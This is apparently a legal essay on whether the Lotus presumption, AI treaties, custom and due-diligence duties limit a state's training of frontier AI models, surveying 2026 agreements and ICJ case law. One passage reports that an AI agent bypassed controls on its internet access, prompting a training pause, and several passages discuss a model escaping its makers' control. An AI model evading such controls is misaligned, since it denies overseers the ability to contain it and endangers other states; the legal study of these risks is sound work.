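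Some scholars cite that opinion as evidence that the Court has abandoned the presumption, since otherwise it would have ruled in favour of the nuclear states. Vöhringer (2021), in *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law*, replies that the presumption did not apply because the Court had already found that humanitarian law and the UN Charter generally prohibited the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court was unsure only whether extreme self-defence was an exception, and a state cannot rely on the presumption once a general prohibition applies.

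This explains why the Court did not say that such use was lawful. But if a general prohibition reverses the presumption, as Vöhringer says, a court that cannot establish an exception should find the act unlawful, and the Court did not do that either. The opinion therefore seems to be a real *non liquet* about the exception, and it does not fit well with a default of either lawfulness or unlawfulness.

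### When one state's freedom injures another

An Hertogen's 2015 article defends the Lotus judgment but rejects the principle that people draw from it, that states may do whatever no rule explicitly forbids. The 1927 majority described international law as serving the coexistence of independent communities and the pursuit of common aims. Hertogen argues that this principle would not create the right conditions for either. In Hertogen's view, sovereignty has inherent limits because each state's sovereignty must be compatible with the equal sovereignty of the others.

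This reading fits the text of the judgment better than the popular maxim does, since the Permanent Court mentioned coexistence just before it said that restrictions cannot be presumed. It also explains why the presumption works well for most domestic policy but seems wrong for an act that could ruin a neighbour. A state can carry on as before when its neighbour changes a tax law, but it has no independence left to respect if the neighbour's act destroys it.

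It is hard to tell which injuries make an act unlawful. States injure each other's interests all the time, by devaluing a currency, subsidising steel or luring away doctors, and most of this is lawful. Hertogen admits that identifying the precise limits on states is much harder than accepting that limits exist. A's sovereignty also needs protecting, and if B could stop any project that alarmed it, A would not be B's equal. So the idea of coexistence is a good reason to interpret general duties seriously, but it does not settle what those duties are. Shahabuddeen's limit is easier to apply because it covers only acts that could end civilisation.

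In the 2002 Arrest Warrant case, about a Belgian warrant for the Congo's foreign minister, Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal associated Lotus with an era of "laissez-faire in international relations" that other tendencies had largely overtaken. Serdy attributes a similar remark from that case to the Court itself, but it comes from the three judges' joint separate opinion, so it carries less authority than he suggests.

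### Has the International Court of Justice ever relied on it?

In a 2007 article, Hugh Handeyside doubts that it has. He concludes that the Court has treated the principle at best as irrelevant and at worst as a misstatement of the law. Vöhringer accepts that the Court avoids citing Lotus but argues that it reasons in the same way. He relies on four cases, some much stronger than others.

In the Anglo-Norwegian Fisheries case of 1951, the Court asked whether any rule prohibited how Norway drew the lines from which it measured its coastal waters, and concluded that the method was "not contrary to international law". Lotus prescribes the same order of inquiry. But the Court also said that drawing maritime limits always has an international aspect and cannot depend on the will of the coastal state alone. Judge Alvarez thought the Lotus approach was already obsolete.

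In the Haya de la Torre case, also from 1951, the Court had to decide whether Colombia must hand a refugee over to Peru. It had already found, in the Asylum judgment, that Colombia had granted him asylum irregularly. The treaty between the two countries did not say whether he must be surrendered, and the Court refused to read that silence as an obligation. It left the matter to political expediency. Vöhringer treats this as the logic of Lotus. The case is a good example of a freedom that is not a right, because Colombia did not have to surrender the man but still had to end the asylum.

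His other two cases are the Nicaragua armaments statement and paragraph 52 of the nuclear weapons opinion. Both clearly support freedom by default, but only for weapons.

The cases show that the Court usually begins by looking for a prohibition, but this does not show that it believes in a general freedom, since any court deciding whether a state broke the law would naturally begin there. Handeyside seems right that the Court has not adopted the broad principle, and Vöhringer seems right that the Court's habits are compatible with it. Serdy says, from experience rather than measurement, that states are positivists "98% of the time", meaning that they recognise only rules that states have made. The exceptions, he says, are states trying to persuade a court that their opponent has an obligation it never expressly agreed to. B would be one of those exceptions.

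### A presumption without the theory of consent

Vöhringer agrees with the critics that the theory behind the Lotus passage is out of date. The judges of 1927 thought rules bind states because states have willed them, but custom, peremptory norms and Security Council decisions can now bind a state that never agreed to the particular rule. The judges also treated a state's sovereignty as a fact that existed before international law, whereas many lawyers now think it comes from that law.

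He argues that the presumption survives because it does not depend on that theory. It requires only that an act count as lawful until someone identifies a prohibition, whatever its source. He applies this to a state that practises torture but has never joined the Convention against Torture or supported a customary ban. One presumes that its conduct is lawful until one finds the peremptory norm against torture, which rebuts the presumption.

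His practical argument is that if states needed authorisation for everything, a government facing an unexpected pandemic could not act until a permissive rule had formed, and international institutions are too weak to act in its place. Neither governments nor their citizens would accept that. Hertogen, whose article he draws on here, makes the same point while rejecting the popular maxim, so one can reject the maxim without requiring permission for every act.

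The argument is convincing against a general requirement of permission, but it does not rule out requiring permission for a narrow class of very dangerous acts, because an emergency measure that protects a population differs from a project that creates the danger. Vöhringer's view also allows for such a requirement, since he thinks that requiring permission for an activity is logically the same as prohibiting it without permission. On his view, the modern rule that a state needs a recognised link before applying its law abroad is also a prohibition, so it does not contradict the presumption.

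Peters describes a similar arrangement when she compares international law with domestic public law, which requires a licence for dangerous activities. She thinks the comparison suits large parts of international law but warns that states have no superior authority over them, so it matters who weighs the competing interests.

The drawback of Vöhringer's defence is that very little could now refute the presumption. If every field that requires permission counts as a field with a broad prohibition, the presumption fails only if freedom stops being the default for international law as a whole. He accepts this, and concedes that some readers may think his version no longer deserves the name Lotus. His version makes only the modest claim, which is hard to dispute, that anyone who says a state has broken the law must be able to point to the law it broke.

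### State A and State B

Suppose B has found no rule about training AI models, both states accept the Court's jurisdiction, and B asks the Court to declare A's training unlawful. A does best if the Court holds that the Lotus presumption closes every gap in the law. The Court would then resolve any doubt about whether an older duty covers the training in A's favour, and rule that A was free to proceed. Even then, the judgment would not oblige B to sell A chips or share research with it.

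Under Simma's approach, B also loses, but the Court might describe the training as merely tolerated. A could not then present the judgment as approval, and B could cite it when asking other governments for a treaty.

If the General Assembly had asked for an advisory opinion, the Court might have found a *non liquet*, for example because it could not tell whether the risk of losing control of a model breached any duty. Neither government would have won, but A could have continued training while lawyers argued, so the uncertainty would have favoured whoever was already building.

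Hertogen's reading gives B a stronger argument. A could not simply point to the lack of a rule, because B could argue that a model that escaped its makers' control would threaten B's existence as an independent state. A would answer that B was claiming a veto over A's industry. The Court would have to weigh how likely and how severe the harm was, and B would need evidence about a system that only A's engineers had examined.

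If Handeyside is right, A cannot claim that the International Court of Justice has endorsed a general freedom to act. A would have to show that states have in practice left one another free to build new technology, which Wani's reading of the 1927 judgment also requires. B would still have no prohibition to cite against A.

Vöhringer's version has the best arguments behind it. Under that version, A keeps the presumption but can no longer answer B by saying it never agreed to any limit. A customary duty could bind A without its individual consent, even if states had developed that duty for rivers and factories. B would have to show that the duty extends to a training run.

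## Has any state accepted a limit on building frontier AI?

As of late November 2026, no treaty limits how capable an AI model a state may build. B would still look for a more specific duty that A has accepted before trying to extend an older general duty to A's training run. The instruments in the table are all law. Some come close to the training of a frontier model, but none forbids it.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Stage it reaches |
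|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Mainly deployment and use |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies that put AI on the EU market | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Release, with some duties that start during training |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) | Parties to the Protocol | Decide whether using a new weapon would be unlawful | Development, but only of weapons and ways of fighting |
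| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Its parties | Never develop the weapons, and stop others at home from doing so | Development of the weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Its parties | The same, and never help anyone to do it | Development of the weapons, and help with it |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | All UN members | Keep such weapons, and technology for making them, out of private hands | Control of listed technology |

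### Two laws written for AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. States outside the Council may join, and the United States and Israel signed on the first day. Until it decides whether to ratify, a state that has signed must avoid defeating the convention's purpose, but it is not bound by the convention's terms. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members.

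The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. Each party chooses whether to apply the same obligations to other companies or to address the risks in some other way. Article 3 exempts most of what worries B. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law, and national defence lies outside the convention altogether. So does research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. B could argue that testing a system that might break out of A's laboratory has that potential. A would answer that the exception concerns how it conducts its tests, not how capable the system is.

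The convention's only mention of bans is in Article 16, which requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain *uses* of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. A party that makes this assessment and decides against a ban has complied.

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations counts as posing systemic risk unless the company shows otherwise. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing long before a large run, this duty can start before training ends. The company must also evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to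 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or make it withdraw the model from the market.

But the Commission cannot stop a company from training a model that it never sells in the EU. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, or systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If A is outside the EU, the Act does not bind A's government, so a company in A may owe a fine for ignoring the Act without A having wronged B. If both states are members, B could sue A in the EU's court for failing to apply the Act, but the Act sets no limit on capability that A could breach.

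### Reviewing new weapons

The duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies earlier in a system's life, as soon as a party studies, develops or acquires a weapon. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including China and Russia. The United States, India and Israel have not, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross says the duty arguably applies to every state, because a state cannot avoid using unlawful weapons without checking them. That is sensible advice, but a customary duty would be hard to prove because relatively few governments have disclosed a review procedure.

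A company's commercial model would not need a review during training. The duty would arise if A's armed forces studied or acquired the model for fighting, for example to choose targets. They might have to repeat the review after each substantial update, because retraining can change how a model behaves.

The reviewers must decide whether *using* the weapon would be unlawful, for example because it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. They do not have to consider B's fear, which is that the system might escape during development and damage another country in peacetime. The Protocol also does not require A to publish its conclusions, so B might never know whether a review took place.

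### Models that could help make biological or chemical weapons

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva security institute GCSP, lists AI help with biological and chemical weapons among four dangers that the major powers all recognise. It claims that almost no government disputes this particular danger. The treaties on these weapons prohibit activities according to their purpose, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to put it in a bomb.

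Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, and weapons or equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A model is not an agent or a toxin, or equipment for spreading one. But the parties have affirmed at their review conferences that Article I covers developments in any relevant field of science, so a state cannot escape the treaty by having a computer do the design work. If A trained a model to design a pathogen for its army, A would be developing a biological weapon, and the training would be part of the breach. A drug company could lawfully train an identical model to design vaccines.

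A 2022 chemistry experiment shows how little may separate the two cases. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug discovery company had a model that searched for useful molecules and penalised toxic ones. For a conference on chemical weapons, they changed it to reward toxicity. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of the molecules, and their purpose was to warn people. A state that used the same code to choose a new nerve agent for production would be violating the Chemical Weapons Convention.

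The treaties also restrict helping others. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, parties may not assist any state or international organisation to make the weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention is wider and bars its parties from assisting *anyone*, "in any way", to do what the treaty forbids. If a ministry in A published a model that gave reliable instructions for making a nerve agent, B could call that assistance. A would reply that chemistry textbooks help poisoners too, and that assistance implies knowing what the recipient intends. B's argument would be much stronger if A had tested the model and knew what it could do. Even then, the breach would be releasing the model, and A could keep training it privately.

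If a company released the model, B would rely on the duty in both conventions to prevent others from developing the weapons on a party's territory. B could argue that a government that lets a company publish such a model without safeguards has not taken the necessary measures. This is probably B's best argument from any specific treaty. If it succeeded, A would have to require safeguards but would not have to cap the model's general ability, because a company can sometimes make a model refuse dangerous requests without making it less capable elsewhere.

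Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) binds even states outside these conventions. It requires governments not to support private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such efforts, and to control related materials. Related materials include technology that could be used to design the weapons, but only if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers the technology. So the resolution would require A to control a dangerous model once such a list included models of that kind.

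### Resolutions and declarations without legal force

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, though they can be evidence of custom, as the Court explained when it considered nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus on 21 March 2024. In it, states emphasised that AI must be human-centred in design, development, deployment and use, according to 王 (2026), *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*. The resolution covers only non-military systems. The part that most resembles a prohibition calls on states to refrain from or cease *using* systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Because that request concerns use, it would give B little help in challenging a training run.

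The Assembly has not gone further partly because many governments want more AI. Renata Dwan, who worked on the Global Digital Compact negotiations, says in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that developing countries asked whether talk of safety was a way to deny them access, and that some suspected another Non-Proliferation Treaty. She now sees more agreement about managing risks, but the latest vote shows little of it.

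In late November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) counts 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 and reports objections from the United States and the European Union. According to Sputnik, the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing nations, and excludes military uses. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. If the Assembly adopts it, it will be urging states to spread AI and not to limit it.

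Support for rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human involvement, is much broader. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records a majority that B lacks. But the campaign's allies also need the support of the military powers, because the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus. They did not get it at the Convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

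According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date and quotes the Swiss chair calling the mandate a "concrete result". The mandate commits the parties to further talks but forbids no weapon. Even a binding protocol would concern weapons that choose their own targets, most of which do not need a frontier model.

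The United States also launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, which more than fifty states have endorsed. They undertake, among other things, to conduct legal reviews of military AI systems and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The United States presented these undertakings as non-binding guidelines. The "Blueprint for Action", which governments endorsed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, is also not legally binding. Both documents concern how armed forces develop and use AI, so neither would cover A's civilian laboratory.

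### The agreements of autumn 2026

Governments and companies reached several agreements about AI between September and November 2026. None of them is law.

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls and outside auditors. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation. Even if a court could enforce the accord, other states would gain no rights under it. In the Anglo-Iranian Oil case of 1952, the International Court of Justice held that a contract between Iran and a British oil company was not a treaty with the United Kingdom.

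A few days earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". Their governments published separate accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In the American version, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to establish a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese version is nearly the same but calls it an "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says the next meeting is due by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control. At most, these statements could be read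 as obliging the two countries to hold talks and respond to incident reports.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Chinese state media reported only that Xi had said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

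An oral promise can bind a state, so the lack of a text does not settle the matter. In 1919 the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to the whole of Greenland, and in 1933 the Permanent Court held Norway to his words. But Ihlen had given a definite answer to a definite request, and Denmark could prove what he said. The public knows of the Shenzhen understanding from an interview with one side's treasury secretary, and the other side's account is vaguer. A court would probably treat the understanding as a statement of policy. Even if it were binding, it concerns who decides to fire and leaves both countries free to build whatever they like.

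The Paris Call of 9 November comes closest to a general framework. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the first signatories as six governments (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Bessent joined the discussion. In a later video message, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

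The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), published by the French presidency, commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers are to report known risks publicly, admit independent evaluators and be able to interrupt their systems. Policymakers are to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. That last commitment would matter most to B if governments carried it out, because by making it the signatories concede that the responsibility is still unclear. The Call is a declaration, not a treaty, and Stanciuc's headline reports a safety group's complaint that it "lacks teeth". It contains no shared risk limits, so a signatory could keep every promise in it and still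 build a far more capable model than any that exists now.

Later that month, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it in place by the following year, with independent oversight. His request implies that no such framework already bound them.

### What a treaty limiting frontier AI would look like

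The simplest way for A to acquire a limit is to sign a treaty that contains one. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat of human extinction, published a full draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity. No inspector could measure that in advance, so the draft's limits are on computation:

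- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations is forbidden.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train freely.
- Further training of models that exist already may use at most 10²³ operations.

The draft's ceiling is a tenth of the EU threshold for systemic risk. The institute estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would ban a new run of that size. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

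The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms make a limit on computation less effective. The institute cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years after the parties set the ceiling, a training run at the ceiling could achieve what would have taken nine times as much computation when they set it.

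Article II of the draft presumes that any development exceeding the limits without authorisation is aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Among the parties, this would reverse the Lotus presumption for large training runs, since A would need permission instead of being presumed free to proceed.

The precedents are less demanding than the draft. Its example of states acting against a new technology is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bars parties from using or transferring them. As the institute points out, the protocol does not try to stop anyone from testing these weapons or making one by accident. A treaty on superintelligence would have to prevent accidents, so it would have to cover laboratory work. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer model because it bans development, but it has no inspection body. The draft depends on verification because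 its expected leaders, the United States and China, do not trust each other. The institute accepts that the political will for its proposal does not yet exist.

### What the draft would do to a state that never joins

If A stayed out, the agreement would bind it only if it expressly accepted the obligations in writing, as the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires. The Permanent Court applied much the same principle in 1932, when it held that an article of the Treaty of Versailles bound Switzerland, a non-party, only as far as Switzerland had accepted it. The drafters' presumption about large training runs would not apply to A either, so B could not cite that definition to prove that A was building superintelligence.

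But the draft would change A's position considerably, because it places duties on the parties directed at outsiders. Only parties could own chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. The parties would control exports of AI chips and the equipment to make them, and could impose sanctions on a state that persisted. If that failed, they could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. In a footnote, the institute compares a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory to a mass thermonuclear exchange and concludes that the parties must treat it accordingly.

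The institute's comparison is a claim about danger and does not create a legal power over state A. That state would breach no obligation by refusing to join the coalition's treaty, so the treaty could not give the coalition a right to sabotage A's data centres. The coalition would have to find that right in the general law on how states may respond to each other.

Pressure might persuade A to sign, but the validity of its consent would depend on the kind of pressure. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state's consent was obtained by an unlawful threat or use of force. The convention has no such rule about economic pressure. If the coalition withheld chips until A joined, A's consent would be valid. If the coalition threatened to bomb A's data centres, A could probably disown its signature later, when it might be closer to building the AI that the treaty was meant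 to prevent.

### Promises and Security Council decisions

A could also bind itself alone by a public declaration, as France did in the nuclear tests case. Under the guiding principles that the International Law Commission adopted in 2006, the declaration must show an intention to be bound, be made publicly in clear and specific terms, and come from someone with the necessary authority. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers always have that authority, and other officials may have it within their own field. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding may not meet this last requirement, because it is not clear that a treasury secretary can speak for his country on the conduct of war.

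A casual remark does not bind a state, even when its head of state makes it. During a border dispute with Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), the president of Mali told a news agency that his country would accept a mediation commission's decision even if the line ran through its capital. In 1986 a chamber of the International Court of Justice held that he had not bound Mali, since the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one. A president's televised promise that his country would never build superintelligence would probably not bind it either, unless he stated the limit precisely and made clear that other states could rely on it. No government made such a promise in 2026.

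The Security Council could impose a limit without A's specific consent, and Resolution 1540 is a better precedent than its orders to Iraq or North Korea. The resolution applies to every state, does not depend on any state having done wrong, and requires governments to regulate private actors. Private actors also build most frontier models, and the Council could likewise order all states to license large training runs on their territory. It took no such step when it discussed AI on 23 September 2026. The American veto remains the obstacle, since Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted by VOA.

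### Do the pauses and statements of 2026 count towards custom?

Custom is the remaining way a state could have accepted a limit, and B might cite some events of 2026 as evidence. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed controls on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead (Brussels Times).

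A company's conduct is not state practice, so these pauses alone don't show that any state has accepted a limit. OpenAI also attributed them to its wish for better safeguards, not to any rule of international law. The pauses were temporary as well. A company that stops to repair its controls expects to resume, so if it felt bound by any rule, that rule concerned when to train, not whether to.

Government statements can count both as practice and as evidence of *opinio juris* if the government says what it thinks the law is. In 2026 governments mostly said what they wanted rather than what they thought the law was. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed calls at the UN in September for pacing AI development but asked for practical solutions to follow. The signatories of the Paris Call spoke of a "common responsibility", which is less than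 a legal duty. In Barbados, Macron argued that accepting the Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets. That would be a rule of national or EU law, and it would affect what companies may sell. VOA reports that a member of Congress demanded a ban on superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer published a warning, but she was addressing her colleagues and did not speak for the United States.

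National legislation is better evidence. GCSP describes a rough convergence, with South Korea and China both using about 10²⁶ operations as a marker for systems that deserve extra scrutiny. California and New York require companies to report serious incidents, in New York within about 72 hours. If a customary rule is forming, it is more likely to be a duty to test powerful models and report accidents than a ban on building them. But these legislatures did not claim to be carrying out an international obligation. The EU, for instance, based its Act mainly on its power to regulate its internal market. According to GCSP, the American president ordered a voluntary framework in June 2026 under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing.

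The American position carries more weight than most states' positions. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice said that a rule can become custom in a short time, but only if practice is extensive and virtually uniform and includes the states whose interests are specially affected. For frontier AI, those are above all the United States and China, and both are building it.

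Those cases also show how hard it can be for a treaty rule to bind outsiders through custom. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to hold West Germany to the method of dividing the seabed set out in a 1958 convention, which West Germany had signed but never ratified. The Court accepted that a treaty rule can become binding on everyone, but found that this one had not. A future ban on superintelligence could become binding this way more easily if most states, including both leading powers, joined and then obeyed it because they thought the law required them to. The general undertaking not to build superintelligence would be a better candidate than a precise ceiling such as 10²⁴ operations, which the parties would expect to revise.

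Trump's remarks are too general to count as an early objection that would exempt the United States. An objector must reject a particular rule as it takes shape, but Trump opposed regulation in general, before any proposed rule had much support.

State practice could also develop into a rule in A's favour. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 without asking other states' permission, they did not protest as it passed over their territory. Ten years later, states wrote the freedom to explore and use outer space into a treaty. If governments watch A train larger and larger models and say nothing about the law, A will be able to cite their silence.

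## Do general duties to prevent harm restrict the building of frontier AI?

Even under the Lotus presumption, a state is free to act only if no rule prohibits it, and the rule need not mention AI. Customary law contains a duty to prevent transboundary harm, under which a state must not let activities under its control cause significant damage to other states. If that duty covers a training run in A, B can rely on it without a treaty on AI or a new custom. This is B's strongest argument, but its difficulty is that courts developed the duty in disputes about fumes, mines, rivers and the climate.

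### How the duty developed

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate, and in 1941 the tribunal declared that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" so as to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. The tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so it relied heavily on US Supreme Court cases between American states. It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and limited how much sulphur the smelter could release, but did not close it.

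The Trail Smelter award helps B because the polluter was a company, like most builders of frontier models. But the tribunal had years of measurements of actual damage, whereas B is worried about damage that hasn't happened.

The Corfu Channel case of 1949 arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. The Court said that a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to infringe another state's rights. Albania's control of its territory did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines. But because an injured state often cannot collect evidence in another state's territory, the Court allowed Britain to prove knowledge by inference, and it relied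 partly on the close watch Albania had kept on the channel.

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court said that states have a general duty to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. This duty does not require fumes or a shared border, but the Court was speaking about the environment.

The Pulp Mills case of 2010 concerned two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. The Court said the duty requires a state to use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. It added that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment for an industrial project that could seriously affect another state. Uruguay had breached a treaty by authorising the mills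 before it properly informed Argentina. But Argentina did not prove that the mill already in operation had polluted the river unlawfully, and the Court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle it.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court held that the duty to prevent harm also protects the climate system. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct damage across a border, such as fumes blowing from one country into the next, and not a process to which every state contributes. It said the wrong is a state's failure to take appropriate action, not the emissions themselves. That failure might include granting licences for fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuel production.

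The opinion does not bind A, but it is strong evidence of what the customary duty requires. It also shows that the duty can cover a kind of harm that nobody had in mind in 1941.

### The climate opinion and the Lotus presumption

The Court did not cite Lotus when it set out the applicable law, the customary duties or the rules on responsibility. The General Assembly had asked what obligations states have, and the participants generally agreed that a customary duty to prevent environmental harm exists. Because of that agreement, as with humanitarian law in 1996, the Court did not need to decide what would follow if there were no rule.

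According to CILJ, the blog of the *Cambridge International Law Journal*, five separate opinions and six declarations accompany the advisory opinion. In a joint declaration, Judges Bhandari and Cleveland said the Court could have been more assertive about fossil fuels. Their complaint was about how much the duty demands, so it does not help A or B on who has to prove a rule.

Jahn and Suchantke come closer to the Lotus question in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*. They observe that states long treated the freedom to emit greenhouse gases on their own territory as part of their sovereignty, and argue that the opinion places this "carbon sovereignty" under a duty of justification. If they are right, a state still starts with the freedom to emit, but must be able to justify how it uses that freedom. B would like A to be in the same position over AI. But the Court could rely on three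 climate treaties and a scientific record that it called indisputable, and B has nothing comparable for AI.

The Court also declined to discuss compensation for harm from acts that international law does not prohibit, because it thought the General Assembly had not asked about it. This gap matters to B because A could take every reasonable precaution and still host the company whose model causes a disaster. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, proposes strict liability, which does not depend on fault, and shared compensation funds for cross-border AI harm. The proposal draws on regimes such as those for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries. States would have to create such a scheme, and Tran acknowledges that rivalry over AI makes cooperation difficult.

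### What due diligence would ask of A

The duty to prevent harm is a duty of due diligence, so it requires A to try to prevent harm but not to succeed. In the climate opinion, the Court divided due diligence into several elements. If the duty extends to AI, these elements can be applied to a training run.

The duty arises only if there is a risk of significant harm. The Court judges the risk by probability and severity together, so a graver danger calls for more care. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, which are not a treaty, expressly cover "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". B therefore would not have to show that a catastrophe was likely. *Principles of Responsible State Behavior with Respect to Activities within the Lifecycle* (Maroz, 2026) already uses the Court's test of probability and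 severity to discuss the risks of AI to international security.

The Court said that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a danger, so a government could not avoid responsibility by never asking what its companies' models can do. The Court excuses states that lack the resources to gather this information, but A could not use that excuse. A state with a developed economy and capable institutions owes more care than a poor one, and few states have better access to AI expertise than one that hosts a leading company.

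A would then have to assess the risk before the activity began. The Court leaves the content of an assessment largely to each state, so B could not dictate which tests A's company ran. It has been stricter with states that make no assessment. In 2015 it held that Costa Rica had breached international law by building a road along the San Juan River, on its border with Nicaragua, without first assessing the effects. Costa Rica argued that it had faced an emergency, but the Court found that it had not shown one. A might argue that its rivals left it no time for an assessment, but that argument would be weak if A had chosen to join the race.

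If the assessment confirmed a risk of significant harm, A might have to notify B and consult it in good faith about preventive measures. A would be reluctant to disclose an advanced AI project to a possible rival, but the 2001 articles allow a state to withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and provides as much information as it can. B might learn that A planned a large training run and what safeguards applied, without learning how the model worked.

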